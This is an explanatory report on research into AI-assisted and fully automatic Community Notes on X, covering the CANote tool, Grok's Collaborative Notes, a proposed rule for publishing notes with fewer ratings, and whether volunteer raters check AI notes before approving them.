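Some designers want AI to assist human writers instead of replacing them. *CANote* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that splits a post into separate claims, finds evidence for and against each one, and drafts a note with its sentences linked to their sources. The user can correct every step.

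The researchers recruited 52 people through a Prolific category for fact-checkers and 52 lay users. Only ten of the first group reported professional fact-checking experience, compared with seven of the lay users, so the two groups differed less than you would expect from their names. Half of each group used CANote. The others searched and wrote for themselves, though they also had a general AI assistant on screen.

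| | CANote | Without CANote | Fully automatic AI notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writing time | 5.33 minutes | 5.96 minutes | – |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| X's automated quality score | 0.09 | −1.71 | 0.08 |

CANote greatly improved the notes but did not significantly reduce writing time or reported effort, and its users felt less ownership of what they had written. The fully automatic notes scored about as well as the CANote notes, so the human work added little or nothing by these measures. That could be because both measures reflect how a note comes across to raters, who might not notice a factual error that a careful writer would remove.

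X has also tried Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then revise it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The drafts generally improved with revision, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Even if the 1.8% counts every version separately, at most about 3% of the posts had a note that reached helpful status.

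The main problem seems to have been a shortage of raters. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Suggesting a change takes less work than writing a note, but each new version needs new ratings.

### Publishing notes with fewer ratings

The most direct way to save raters' effort is to require fewer ratings per note. X's formula pulls a note's score toward zero until many ratings have come in. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that met X's other main conditions. About a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had.

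Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X published earlier. The comparison uses eight measures, including support and opposition from each political side. The note must also qualify after one additional strongly negative rating.

Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's past ratings for 857,256 notes. The rule would have published 35,945 notes that X did not. Where both systems published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes, which gives a check on quality. These users rated the added notes about as highly as the notes that only X had published (86% helpful for both), but lower than X's published notes overall (91%).

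The replay could not show how earlier publication would change later ratings, and ratings on X tend to become more polarised once a note is public. The rule would also let five established accounts working together get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%, although a single account would find it harder to block a note. The rule would not help a hard claim whose note hardly anyone rates, because a note needs the equivalent of about eight supportive ratings to qualify.

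### Remedies for hard claims

If volunteers avoid hard claims to save effort, X could send stalled claims to professional fact-checkers. This would replace some of the volunteers' research, but it works only if X can tell which claims need an expert. Ratings of difficulty are a poor guide, since the two people who judged each of Wack and colleagues' vaccine posts hardly agreed on how difficult it was. X could instead look for posts whose notes have gone a day without enough ratings, and keep these separate from notes on which raters are deadlocked.

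Professionals would also need the time and money to respond. Laprevotte cites research on the 2022 midterms in which the median fact-check appeared four days after a false story began. X would also have to decide how to use the professional's verdict. If it is only another proposed note, volunteers still have to rate it. If X shows it without the volunteers' approval, people who distrust fact-checkers may reject it. None of the studies above tested such a system.

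Giving raters more credit for difficult ratings would work only if people skip hard claims because the reward is too small for the effort, and if X can recognise good work. X currently tests whether a rating matches the note's final status. A larger reward for passing that test might attract people who guess the outcome without reading the evidence. X could reduce this problem by checking some ratings against a later expert investigation, but it would then need experts again.

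Payment made people slightly more accurate in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, but that does not show that credit would lead volunteers to take on harder claims. R Street suggests badges, extra features and free subscriptions for accurate raters, but it did not test any of these and acknowledges that material rewards carry the highest risk of gaming.

Alerting experienced raters can work only if they have time to spare and judge fairly. X's current alerts favour notes that are already doing well, and no study described here has tested alerts about neglected notes.

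De and colleagues' findings suggest that such alerts might reach experienced but politically polarised raters. The people who rated collaborative notes had an average of 936 past ratings, compared with 252 for other raters, and their political positions were more polarised. Notes improved more when suggestions came from very active raters, and less when they came from politically extreme ones. X would do better to choose experienced raters from across the political range than to alert whoever rates the most. Otherwise, notes that have too few ratings could get plenty of them without raters reaching agreement.

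### Do raters check AI notes before approving them?

A confidently worded AI note with several links may look as if someone has already done the checking. A hurried rater could approve it on that impression, much as a reader accepts a plausible headline. The rater would save effort, but any errors in the note would get through.

The available evidence fits this worry but does not confirm it. In Li and Bakker's data, raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes on the same posts (58.2% compared with 51.2%). The AI writer's sources were also somewhat more reliable according to independent ratings of the cited websites. But a reliable website may not support the sentence that cites it, and X's data do not show whether a rater opened the link.

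The AI notes were longer than the human notes and used more difficult language, so if raters trusted them too much, it would more likely be because of their neutral tone and sources than because of simple wording. X labels AI notes on the rating form, which could make some raters more suspicious. In Collaborative Notes, 4.8% of suggestions objected to any use of AI.

Raters often complain that notes are unnecessary, so they do not approve everything. But a rater can see that a joke needs no correction without checking any facts, so these complaints are weak evidence of careful reading. R Street says its data cannot show whether raters treat notes differently when they know that AI wrote them.

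Chuai and colleagues cite research in which readers believed true claims less after an AI model had wrongly labelled them false. This shows that a mistaken AI verdict can mislead readers, but the research did not test volunteers deciding whether to publish one. A direct test would show raters polished and clumsy notes containing the same factual error and record how often they opened the source before approving each one.

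The answer matters for another R Street proposal, to have AI models rate notes too, with less weight than humans. This would reduce the rating work itself, but an AI rater that relies on the same sources as an AI writer, or on a similar model, may miss the same mistakes. Adding more such raters would do little to catch them.
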